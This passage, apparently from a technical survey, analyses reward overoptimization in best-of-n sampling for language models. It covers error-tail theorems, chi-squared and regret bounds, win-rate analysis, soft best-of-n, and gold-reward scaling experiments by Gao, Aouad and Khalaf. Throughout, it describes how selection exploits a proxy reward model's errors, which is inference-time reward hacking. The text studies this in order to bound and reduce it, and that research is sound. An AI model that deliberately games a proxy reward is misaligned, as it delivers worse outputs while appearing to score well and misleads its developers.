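Two of their theorems follow this pattern. If quality has no upper limit and each added point multiplies the error's tail probability by a factor that tends to zero, as it does for a Gaussian, then average quality above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is *subexponential* (roughly, a large sum of two errors almost always comes from one large error) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to that of the base policy.

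Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. If the errors have mean 1 and quality is Gaussian with variance τ², each extra point of quality always multiplies the chance of success by e, which shifts the quality distribution up by τ². With τ = 1, the winner's quality levels off at one point above average as n grows, while the overstatement keeps growing like log n.

Kwa and colleagues tested best-of-N on simulated scores, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each value. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has somewhat heavier tails. The errors had a standard deviation of 1, except those drawn from the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite.

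| Error | Normal quality | Student's t quality (10 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rises throughout | Rises throughout |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | Rises, then falls | Rises, with a much later peak |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| Lognormal | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| Lévy | Never clearly improves | Never clearly improves |

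In the five cases marked "rises, then falls", the decline began at an N of about 100 or 1,000. Kwa and colleagues put the late peak at an N of around 100,000, with a decline afterwards. That is larger than any N they say they tested, so the evidence for this decline comes more from the theorem than from the simulation.

The tails of the two distributions explain the turning point. With normal quality and errors that follow Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, quality alone exceeds 4 in 2.3% of samples and error alone does so in 0.3%. For a threshold of 8, these rates fall to 0.003% and 0.04%. The top score is therefore more likely to come from high quality in a small batch and from a large error in a large batch.

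The lognormal error with Student's t quality doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because quality's power-law tail eventually becomes heavier than the error's tail. But with a standard lognormal, that crossover happens only at scores far too rare to appear among 65,536 samples. Over the testable range, the error has the heavier tail and quality falls.

### A bound on the score does not protect quality

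Best-of-n collapses in the simulation by Kwa and colleagues but is well controlled in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, partly because the two cover different errors. Quality fell in the simulation for lognormal, Student's t and Lévy errors, which all have tails heavier than any Weibull's, so the theorem does not apply to them.

But even if the theorem had applied, it would not have ruled out a fall in quality. It limits only the winner's score, which can grow slowly even when all of the growth is error. Weibull errors with θ = 1/2, for example, are both sub-Weibull and subexponential. With Gaussian quality, the score grows no faster than (log n)², yet the winner's quality still returns to the base policy's average. By a rough calculation, if quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's quality is 0.35 above average for n = 1,000 and 0.17 above for n = 1,000,000.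 With Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation, it would be 2.29 above average for n = 1,000.

Rescaling a score can also give it heavy tails without affecting best-of-n. In some experiments, Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to the eighth power and keeping the sign. This changes what reinforcement learning does, and they found that with a KL penalty the score kept rising while a stronger reward model's rating eventually fell. Best-of-n would still select the same response, because the transformation preserves the order of the scores.

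Capping the scores affects best-of-n because it creates ties. If many candidates reach the cap and the system picks among them at random, the winner's expected quality is the average quality of all samples at or above the cap. Increasing n then no longer favors the most extreme errors. A cap near the score where quality peaks would keep most of the benefit of selection, but finding that score requires an independent measure of quality.

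### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models. The scores from a small model, based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, looked approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. So did the scores from a larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, on 16,000 short texts written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, with a tail heavier than a Gaussian's and one outlier. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

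They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for.

These measurements are of the score, not the error. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, since another heavy tail would otherwise have to cancel the error's, but it doesn't give the error's size or shape. A sample of 16,000 texts is large enough to study errors that occur once in a few thousand outputs, which is enough for n in the hundreds but not for n = 65,536. A model with a limited input length has only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed.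 The practical concern is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that n samples reach.

The tail also depends on the base policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. With a KL penalty, the scores of its outputs developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's. A Rényi divergence penalty reduced this. Best-of-n samples from an ordinary chat model would rarely include such sequences. If developers had already trained the base policy against the same reward model, its samples might include them more often, and a tail measured before that training would no longer be a good guide.

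Quality may suffer even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. The scorer makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 on outputs within one point of average quality, and none on the rest. As the score threshold rises, high scores increasingly come from mediocre outputs with large errors, and average quality above the threshold falls from about 0.7 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.3 at a threshold of 4. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as zero, but at very high thresholds it rises again toward 1, because the better of the mediocre outputs need smaller errors to pass. If the errors were Gaussian and independent of quality, the average would grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this kind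 explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline with reward models whose scores were probably light-tailed.

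## A reward model known only to be accurate on average

Developers rarely know how often a reward model makes very large errors, but they can estimate an average, such as the mean squared error under the base policy, from a modest set of independently judged outputs. Let Δ be the scoring error of an output and ε the root mean square of Δ over the base policy's outputs, so that the mean squared error is ε². If the errors average zero, ε is their standard deviation.

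Knowing ε is enough to put an upper bound on the overstatement, but the bound grows like ε√(n/2), much faster than the √(2 log n) growth for Gaussian errors. At n = 100 the bound is about 7ε, while Gaussian errors with standard deviation ε produce an overstatement of 2.5ε.

### The chi-squared bound

Let w be the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an output's probability. The average error under the best-of-n policy is the average of wΔ under the base policy. Since Δ averages zero there, subtracting 1 from w changes nothing:

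overstatement = E[wΔ] = E[(w − 1)Δ]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares, so

overstatement ≤ ε · √E[(w − 1)²]

The average E[(w − 1)²] is the *chi-squared divergence* of the best-of-n policy from the base policy. Like the Rényi divergence of order 2, it depends on the square of w instead of its logarithm. For untied scores, w = n·u^(n−1) at rank u, and

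E[(w − 1)²] = ∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du − 1 = n²/(2n−1) − 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1)

Mroueh lists the same expression as an upper bound that also holds when scores are tied, using the same data processing argument he uses for KL divergence. The overstatement is therefore at most ε(n−1)/√(2n−1).

This bound holds even when candidates differ in quality and the errors depend on that quality. The errors can have heavy tails, as long as their variance is finite. For Gaussian errors, this bound is slightly lower than the KL bound at n = 2 (0.58ε compared with 0.62ε), but the KL bound is lower from n = 4 onward.

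No tighter bound is possible without more information about the errors, because Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when Δ is proportional to w − 1. For n = 100 and equally good outputs, such a reward model overrates the 4.5% of outputs it scores highest by up to 14ε and underrates most of the others by about 0.14ε. On average, it overstates the reward of the selected output by 7.02ε, which equals the bound.

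### One overrated output in a hundred

A simpler reward model comes almost as close. Suppose all outputs are equally good, and the model scores 99% of them correctly but overrates the remaining 1% by 10ε. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × (10ε)² = ε², as required. The overrated outputs might share a phrase or layout that the reward model scores too highly.

A sample from the overrated region beats any sample from outside it. The chance that at least one of 100 samples comes from that region is 1 − 0.99^100, or 0.63, so the winner's score is too high by 6.3ε on average. Subtracting the model's average error of 0.1ε leaves 6.2ε, compared with a bound of 7.0ε.

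The next table adds a region that is 100 times rarer and overrated by 100ε, which gives the same mean squared error. All values are in units of ε, before subtracting the average error.

| n | 1 in 100 overrated by 10ε | 1 in 10,000 overrated by 100ε | Gaussian errors | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 22.3 |
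| 10,000 | 10.0 | 63.2 | 3.9 | 70.7 |

With 16 samples, both regions do less damage than Gaussian errors because the samples usually miss them. The damage comes close to the bound when n is about one over the region's probability, then levels off. The √n growth therefore describes the worst reward model for each n, and no single reward model with bounded errors sustains it as n keeps increasing.

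The KL bound at n = 100 is 2.69σ, where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the errors. Here σ is 3.27ε, more than three times the standard deviation, so the bound is 8.8ε, which allows an overstatement of 6.2ε. Using the standard deviation for σ would wrongly rule that overstatement out. For the rarer region σ is 23ε, and making the region rarer still raises σ without limit while ε stays the same.

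### Regret under a mean squared error

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that only the mean squared error is known. An algorithm can sample outputs and access their scores and base probabilities, but not their true rewards, which lie between 0 and a known maximum. The paper measures the algorithm's performance by its *regret*, a chosen comparator policy's expected true reward minus the algorithm's. Missing good outputs and picking overrated ones both increase regret.

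The comparator is harder to match the larger its *coverage* C, which is one plus its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. A large C means the base policy seldom produces what the comparator produces. For example, a comparator that answers only from the best 1% of the base policy's outputs has C = 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret much below ε√C. To see why, suppose the reward model underrates a region with base probability 1/C by ε√C, instead of overrating it, which again gives a mean squared error of ε². An algorithm can't detect this mistake from the scores, and a comparator that answers only from this region gains ε√C over ordinary outputs.

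For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by

C · log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term reflects the risk that the batch contains nothing as good as the comparator's output, and it falls with n. The second is the exploitable error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal at n = (C/ε)^(2/3), where each is C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, that means about 137 samples and a regret of about 0.12, while the limit for any algorithm is about 0.04. A better reward model increases the ratio between the best-of-n guarantee and this limit, since reducing ε by a factor of eight lowers the limit by a factor of eight but the guarantee by only a factor of four.

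The dependence on ε can't be improved for best-of-n. For every n, Huang and colleagues construct a case with bounded coverage in which the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), using responses that the base policy rarely produces and the reward model misjudges. The case can change with n, as it does in the table above. Their result limits what a developer who knows only ε and C can guarantee, but best-of-n may do much better with a particular reward model.

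Best-of-n does match the limit, up to a logarithm, if C is replaced by the largest factor by which the comparator raises any output's probability. For a comparator that draws at random from the best 1% of outputs, the largest factor and C are both 100, so best-of-n is close to optimal. But suppose a comparator puts 0.1% of its probability on outputs that it makes 1,000 times as likely, and otherwise follows the base policy. Then C is about 2 and the largest factor is 1,000. Huang and colleagues expect such large differences between the two to be common.

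Right-or-wrong tasks are another exception. If every true reward and every score is 0 or 1, each error has size one, and ε² is the share of outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so it returns a wrongly scored output with probability at most nε². For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the best n rises to 400 and the regret falls to about 0.04, the same as the limit. Best-of-n therefore falls short of the optimum because of errors of intermediate size, such as a region of probability 1/n that is overrated by ε√n.

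Huang and colleagues propose replacing best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism, which accepts each sample with a probability that rises with its score. Its guarantee reaches ε√C and doesn't worsen as n grows.

### Win rate and the case for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by changing what counts as success. They are responding to a paper that Block co-wrote. They point out that in that paper's experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the proposed replacement or needed fewer samples. They also argue that for open-ended tasks such as dialogue, nobody observes a numerical true reward, because people only say which of two responses they prefer.

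They therefore use the *win rate*, the probability that a policy's output is truly better than a fresh sample from the base policy, with ties counted as half a win. Beirami and colleagues proved that the win rate for best-of-n can't exceed n/(n+1). That ceiling is 90.9% for 10 samples, 99.0% for 100 and 99.9% for 1,000, so going beyond 100 samples can raise it by at most one percentage point.

Sriraman and Block also replace the mean squared error with the *pairwise error*. If there are no ties, this is the share of pairs of base samples that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error, but it doesn't change the pairwise error or which sample best-of-n selects.

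They bound the shortfall in win rate, up to a constant, by the sum of two terms. The first is the product of n, the pairwise error and a logarithm. The second measures how much of the comparator's probability lies on outputs that are more than about n times as likely under the comparator as under the base policy. They then prove that for every algorithm there are cases where the shortfall is nearly as large, so best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to the logarithm.

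Win rate gives little weight to the rare, extremely valuable outputs that matter when analyzing expected reward. If one output in 10,000 is worth a million times as much as the rest, it can dominate the expected reward, but finding it counts as only one more win. Sriraman and Block say this is why the earlier lower bounds don't carry over.

Overrated outputs are still a problem. Return to the region with base probability 1/100, but let quality vary continuously, with the same distribution inside and outside the region. Suppose the reward model ranks outputs outside the region correctly, but puts everything in the region above everything else, in an order unrelated to quality. Its pairwise error is about 1%. If no sample comes from the region, best-of-n picks the truly best one. If any does, the winner is no better on average than a random sample, so

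win rate = 0.99ⁿ · n/(n+1) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) · ½

The win rate rises to 87.6% at n = 14, then falls to 68% at n = 100 and 50% at n = 1,000. If quality is Gaussian, the expected quality of the selected answer peaks later, at n = 23. Between 14 and 23 samples, the rising chance of selecting an average answer lowers the win rate, but the other selected answers improve enough that expected quality still rises.

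Sriraman and Block argue that Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal only because of the assumptions they made. That is fair when people can only compare answers, but less convincing when the size of a mistake matters, because win rate counts a slightly worse answer the same as a disastrous one.

The two theorems also use different measures of the reward model's error, pairwise error and mean squared error, and a small error on one measure does not guarantee a small error on the other. A reward model that multiplies every true reward by a large constant has no pairwise error but an enormous mean squared error. Conversely, Sriraman and Block consider a policy that gives an excellent answer with probability p and otherwise one of many nearly equal answers. Small random errors can change the order of the nearly equal answers, so at p = 0.1 the reward model gets at least a fifth of all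 pairs wrong, however small ε is. These mistakes barely reduce expected reward but can greatly reduce win rate.

Public benchmarks often compare a model with a strong fixed opponent such as GPT-4 instead of its own base policy, so the ceiling n/(n+1) doesn't apply. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to this case, but its error term grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for any output to the base policy's. If the opponent often writes answers that the base policy almost never writes, L can be so large that the bound is useless.

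One proposal for stopping the decline at large n is to pick at random from the top 1/M of the samples by score. With M = 14 and a very large n, this gives a win rate of 90% in the example, compared with 50% for best-of-n.

### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-n* picks each of the n samples with a probability that rises with its score:

P(pick sample i) = exp(β · scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · scoreⱼ)

Soft best-of-n picks a sample at random when β = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as β grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, in its ICLR 2026 version, proves that for scores between 0 and 1 the KL divergence from the base policy is at most log(n/(1 + (n−1)e^(−β))). This bound never exceeds β, however large n is, so a developer who keeps β fixed can increase n without the divergence growing indefinitely.

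An earlier workshop version of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* used raw rewards. The ICLR version replaces both the score and the true reward by their ranks under the base policy, from 0 to 1, because an error that leaves the order intact can't mislead best-of-n. If there are no ties, an output's true rank is its chance of beating a fresh base sample, so the average true rank is the win rate. The paper thus agrees with Sriraman and Block about what to maximize, but it measures the reward model's accuracy differently, by a *tilted error*:

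ε_β² = (1/β) · log E[exp(βΔ²)]

Here Δ is the error in rank. As β approaches zero, ε_β becomes the ordinary root mean square, and as β grows it approaches the largest error of all. For very large n, the bounds on regret relative to the best possible policy are

best-of-n: ε_∞ · (√A + √B)

soft best-of-n: ε_β · (√A + √B) + (log B)/β

where 1/A is the base probability of getting a top-scoring output and 1/B that of getting a truly best one. Softening replaces the largest error with a smaller, averaged one, at the price of the last term. It has the lower bound if some β reduces the error term by more than (log B)/β. With a perfect reward model there is no error to reduce, and best-of-n has the lower bound.

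The bound for best-of-n doesn't grow with n, unlike that of Huang and colleagues, but it is seldom informative for language models. When A and B are both 10,000, the bound is below the largest possible regret, 1, only if no output's rank is wrong by more than 0.005. Long texts usually have far smaller probabilities. Comparing two such upper bounds can't show that softening reduces the actual regret.

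In the example with the overrated region, softening does help. With β = 15 and a very large n, the soft rule has a win rate of 87%, about the same as ordinary best-of-n at its best n. This result depends on ranking the scores. On the rank scale, the overrated outputs are only slightly above the best of the other outputs, so the rule often picks one of those instead. On the raw scale, the overrated outputs could be so far ahead that the rule would almost always pick an overrated one.

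The paper's experiment used answers to adversarial safety prompts and treated a language model's judgement as the true reward. With a weak reward model, harmlessness declined at large n under best-of-n, and softening reduced the decline. The effect was small, with plotted scores roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalized scale.

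## Language models measured against a gold-standard reward

Testing whether larger values of n make outputs worse requires a measure of quality other than the proxy. Human evaluation at values of n in the thousands would take far too many judgments, so many experiments use a large reward model instead and define its score, the *gold reward*, as true quality. The experimenter trains smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, selects outputs with a proxy, and scores the selected outputs with the gold model.

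### One pool of samples for every n

The direct way to measure best-of-1,000 is to draw 1,000 answers, keep the one with the highest proxy score and record its gold reward. Each batch yields one measurement, and measuring best-of-500 requires new batches. In an appendix to the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer answers. It draws one pool of N answers to a prompt, then averages the gold reward of the answer with the highest proxy score over every possible batch of n answers from the pool.

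Nobody has to list the batches. Sort the pool by proxy score, from lowest to highest. The answer in position i wins a batch if the batch contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, this gives

estimated gold reward at n = Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] · (gold reward of answer i)

Suppose a pool has five answers whose gold rewards, in order of proxy score, are 2, 3, 6, 8 and 6. The middle columns of the table show each answer's weight.

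| n | Gold 2 | Gold 3 | Gold 6 | Gold 8 | Gold 6 (top proxy score) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |

The pool has ten possible batches of three, and the answer with the top proxy score wins six of them. The estimate falls after n = 3 because the proxy ranks an answer with a gold score of 6 above one with a gold score of 8. Applying the same weights to the proxy scores gives the winner's average proxy score.

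The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, but it gets less precise as n approaches N. The answer with the top proxy score has weight n/N, so at n = N the estimate is just that answer's gold reward. All the points on a curve also come from the same answers, so an unlucky pool shifts neighboring points together. A curve can therefore be smooth and still imprecise, so experimenters average over many prompts.

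Nakano and colleagues scored the winners with a second reward model, trained on separate data, because the first model's scores for its own winners would be too high. The second model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected its scores to become too high at larger n, because selection would eventually favor answers that the second model also overrates.

### The 2022 experiment

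Gao and colleagues used this estimator in the experiment that most later work builds on. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The base policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of answers, and the researchers always labeled the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and used the rest for testing. They shifted all rewards so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

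The gold reward first rose with n and then fell, and the same formula fitted the curves for all the proxies:

gold reward = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

They chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new data well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to points they had already seen. For reinforcement learning, a different formula worked better, with log d in place of d inside the bracket.

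Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as proxies got larger, so larger proxies could withstand more selection. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did not follow the trend, and the researchers excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance.

More training data also raised the gold reward, though α and β followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped a lot. A larger base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

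These results are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one proxy's highest-scoring answer among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Its highest-scoring answer among 100 was about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was about a pothole, with 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture this kind of error, where the gold standard departs from what people want.

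### Finding the peak of a fitted curve

Gao and colleagues plot α and β without listing their values, so the following example uses invented ones, α = 1 and β = 0.25. Since d² is the KL divergence, the formula can also be written as

gold reward = α√KL − β·KL

Each additional nat costs a fixed 0.25 in gold reward, while the gain from it gets smaller and smaller. The derivative of the gold reward with respect to d is α − 2βd, which is zero at

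d = α/(2β) = 2

The peak is therefore at 4 nats, where the gold reward is α²/(4β) = 1. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.) The corresponding n satisfies log n − (n−1)/n = 4. For large n the fraction is close to 1, so log n is close to 5 and n is about 147.

| n | KL (nats) | αd | βd² | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
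| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

The peak is very broad. Any n from 17 to about 2,800 gives at least 90% of the maximum gain, so a developer could generate 17 answers instead of the optimal 147 and lose only a tenth of the gain. The best n is also hard to determine, since it would rise from 147 to 378 if β were 10% lower, but a developer who stayed at 147 would lose only about 1% of the new maximum.

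Gao and colleagues calculated d from the KL formula, which overestimates it when the model often gives the same answer more than once. The error doesn't affect converting a peak to n, because the same formula converts n to d and d to n. The error does matter when someone compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning at the same divergence, or applies fitted coefficients to prompts with only a few likely answers.

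### How the measured curves compare with Gaussian theory

If proxy scores are Gaussian, the winner's score is on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean, where mₙ is the expected largest of n standard Gaussian draws. The ratio mₙ/d is 1.28 at n = 2, 1.30 at n = 16 and 1.33 at n = 1,000, and it slowly approaches √2. A plot of the winner's average score against d is therefore nearly a straight line, bending slightly upwards.

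The measured proxy scores came close to this. Gao and colleagues report that the scores eventually grew roughly linearly with d, but the best-of-n curve bent slightly downwards, and a straight line did not fit it well. The simplest explanation is that the proxy scores had a slightly lighter upper tail than a Gaussian.

The agreement for the gold reward is limited to the initial rise. If errors are Gaussian and independent of quality, the winner's gold reward is a fixed fraction w of its proxy score, where w is the share of the score's variance due to quality. The gold curve should then be nearly straight too, with β close to zero.

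*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the ratio of gold to proxy reward as a measure of overoptimization and, under the same Gaussian assumptions, relates a reward model's accuracy to its results after selection. The quality difference and the score difference between two random answers have a correlation of √w, so the proxy ranks a pair correctly with probability

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√w)/π

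In the Gaussian model, a proxy that ranks 75% of random pairs correctly has w = ½, so half of any gain in its score should be real, however large n is. An accuracy of 90% gives w = 0.90. Under this model, a test on random pairs is enough to predict the result of selection at every n. In the 2022 experiment, such a prediction would have failed at large n, where the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward fell.

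Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, which is the effect of ordinary noise. They attribute β mostly to something else.

### Explanations for the decline

Their main candidate is *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection leads to outputs unlike the ones the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy would learn to reward length, and strong selection would then favor answers longer than anyone wants. Their evidence is that β falls smoothly as proxies grow, which they interpret as improving robustness. This evidence is indirect, because larger proxies probably make smaller errors on ordinary answers too.

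Every best-of-n winner is a sample from the base policy, so a winner unlike the training data must also be rare under that policy. If the training pairs came from that policy too, 90,000 comparisons contain up to 180,000 answers. About 180 of these would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompts, where most best-of-1,000 winners come from, but only about three would rank in the top 1 in 60,000. The proxy was therefore trained on very few answers like those it selects at the largest n.

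Two other explanations from the same taxonomy contribute less. In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, such as length when informative answers happen to be long. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like ordinary noise in their data, so it wouldn't explain a decline. In *adversarial Goodhart*, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. They considered their models too weak to do this, but warn that their scaling laws may stop holding once models can.

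Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can also produce a rise and then a fall. But they would make the winner's proxy score curve upwards when plotted against d, growing roughly like d² with exponential errors and much faster with Pareto errors. The measured proxy curve bent slightly downwards, so heavy tails are an unlikely explanation, at least up to n = 60,000.

The best remaining explanation is that the proxy's errors depend on the answer and tend to be larger for the answers it ranks highest. Kwa and colleagues also suspected this and showed that it can happen with light-tailed errors. Extremal Goodhart is one way it could happen.

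### The 2026 re-examination

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and studied how the best achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons M, which the 2022 experiment had left open. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding more prompts as M grew. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and used the pooled estimator to calculate gold rewards for n up to 8,192.

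For each proxy, they took the peak of the gold curve and studied how it changed with M. For the smallest proxies with noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. The same form with log M in place of √log M explained 99.0%, with √M 80%, and with M 57%.

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. When those two curves are matched at both ends of the tested range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise, and each fit used only ten trained models. With noiseless labels, √log M predicted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxy sizes, but not for the smallest. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the pattern persisted, though the fit was looser and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxies.

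Either way, extra data brings slowly diminishing returns. On the √log M curve, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons produces only a tenth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues derive the √log M form from a model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation τ. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, they prove that

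gain in gold reward ≤ τ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the transport inequality applied to the gold reward, and the other part comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. The policy can't do better than choosing the best of those 2pM answers, so the proof for the largest of n Gaussians applies again. Beyond about log(pM) nats, more selection can't bring further gain. Since the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, this suggests raising n at most in proportion to the amount of data.

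However, the model describes the experiment only loosely. It assumes that the answers' qualities are independent, so a comparison gives information only about the two answers compared. But none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so any accuracy the proxies had on the test answers came from generalization. The parameter p is meant to represent this generalization, but the experiment doesn't measure p. The good fit therefore supports √log M as a summary of the data more than it supports the model.

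The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward would decline. Its upper bound levels off instead of falling, and its proof uses the expected gold reward given the comparisons as the proxy. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of shrunken estimate. With it, the winner's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy score, but this isn't guaranteed when the proxy is a trained reward model.

The gold rewards were not Gaussian either. They were skewed towards low values for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. This affects how to interpret β in the 2022 formula, because the gold curve bends downwards even with a perfect scorer if the best answers are only slightly better than the good ones. In an extreme case, where gold rewards are uniform with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect scorer gains 1.53 at n = 16 and can never gain more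 than 1.73. Fitting d(α − βd) to that curve would give a positive β even though the scorer made no errors. An actual fall in gold reward is therefore evidence of a faulty proxy in a way that the bend alone is not.

Several of the 2022 conclusions hold up. Selection still raises the gold reward at first, and more comparisons still raise its peak, by an amount that a simple formula now describes. The 2026 experiment did not refit d(α − βd), so it neither confirms nor refutes that earlier formula. The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons looks less general, because a smooth curve closely fits all ten proxies in each fit, including about three that had no more data than that. Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, but they had already reported that other internal results contradicted this.

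### The turning point in n

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study where the decline begins. They define the *hacking threshold* as the value of n beyond which the gold reward falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. To find it, they convert proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1 under the base policy. If r(u) is the average gold reward of outputs at rank u, best-of-n has an expected gold reward of

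∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Treating n as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the threshold:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for ranks u above e^(−1/n) and negative below, so increasing n moves probability from outputs below that rank to outputs above it. At n = 16, that rank is the 94th percentile. At the threshold value of n, the outputs that gain probability are, on balance, no better than those that lose it.

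One of their examples can be solved exactly. Let r(u) be proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The expected gold reward is then proportional to

n / ((n + 12)(n + 13))

The average gold reward is largest at n = √156, or about 12.5, and is exactly equal for 12 and 13 samples. If the best percentile has a gold reward of 1, a random sample averages 0.19, the best of 12 averages 0.68 and the best of 100 averages 0.27. At n = 156, best-of-n is exactly as good as picking at random, and beyond that it is worse.

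Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the gold reward can have at most one turning point in n, for any bounded r(u). That is too general. Take

r(u) = u¹⁰ − u¹⁰⁰⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰

which always lies between 0 and 1. Since the average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), the expected gold reward is 0.09 at n = 1, 0.82 at n = 100, 0.18 at n = 10,000 and 0.91 at n = 1,000,000. It rises, falls and rises again. The proof relies on a theorem about sign changes that requires a fixed function of u, but the function in the proof changes with n. A narrower claim does hold: if r(u) rises and then falls, with no further turns, the gold reward has at most one peak in n.

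### Experiments on the turning point

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy equal to the true reward, except at the top of the scale, where they reversed the relationship. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n improved at first and then got worse. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards.

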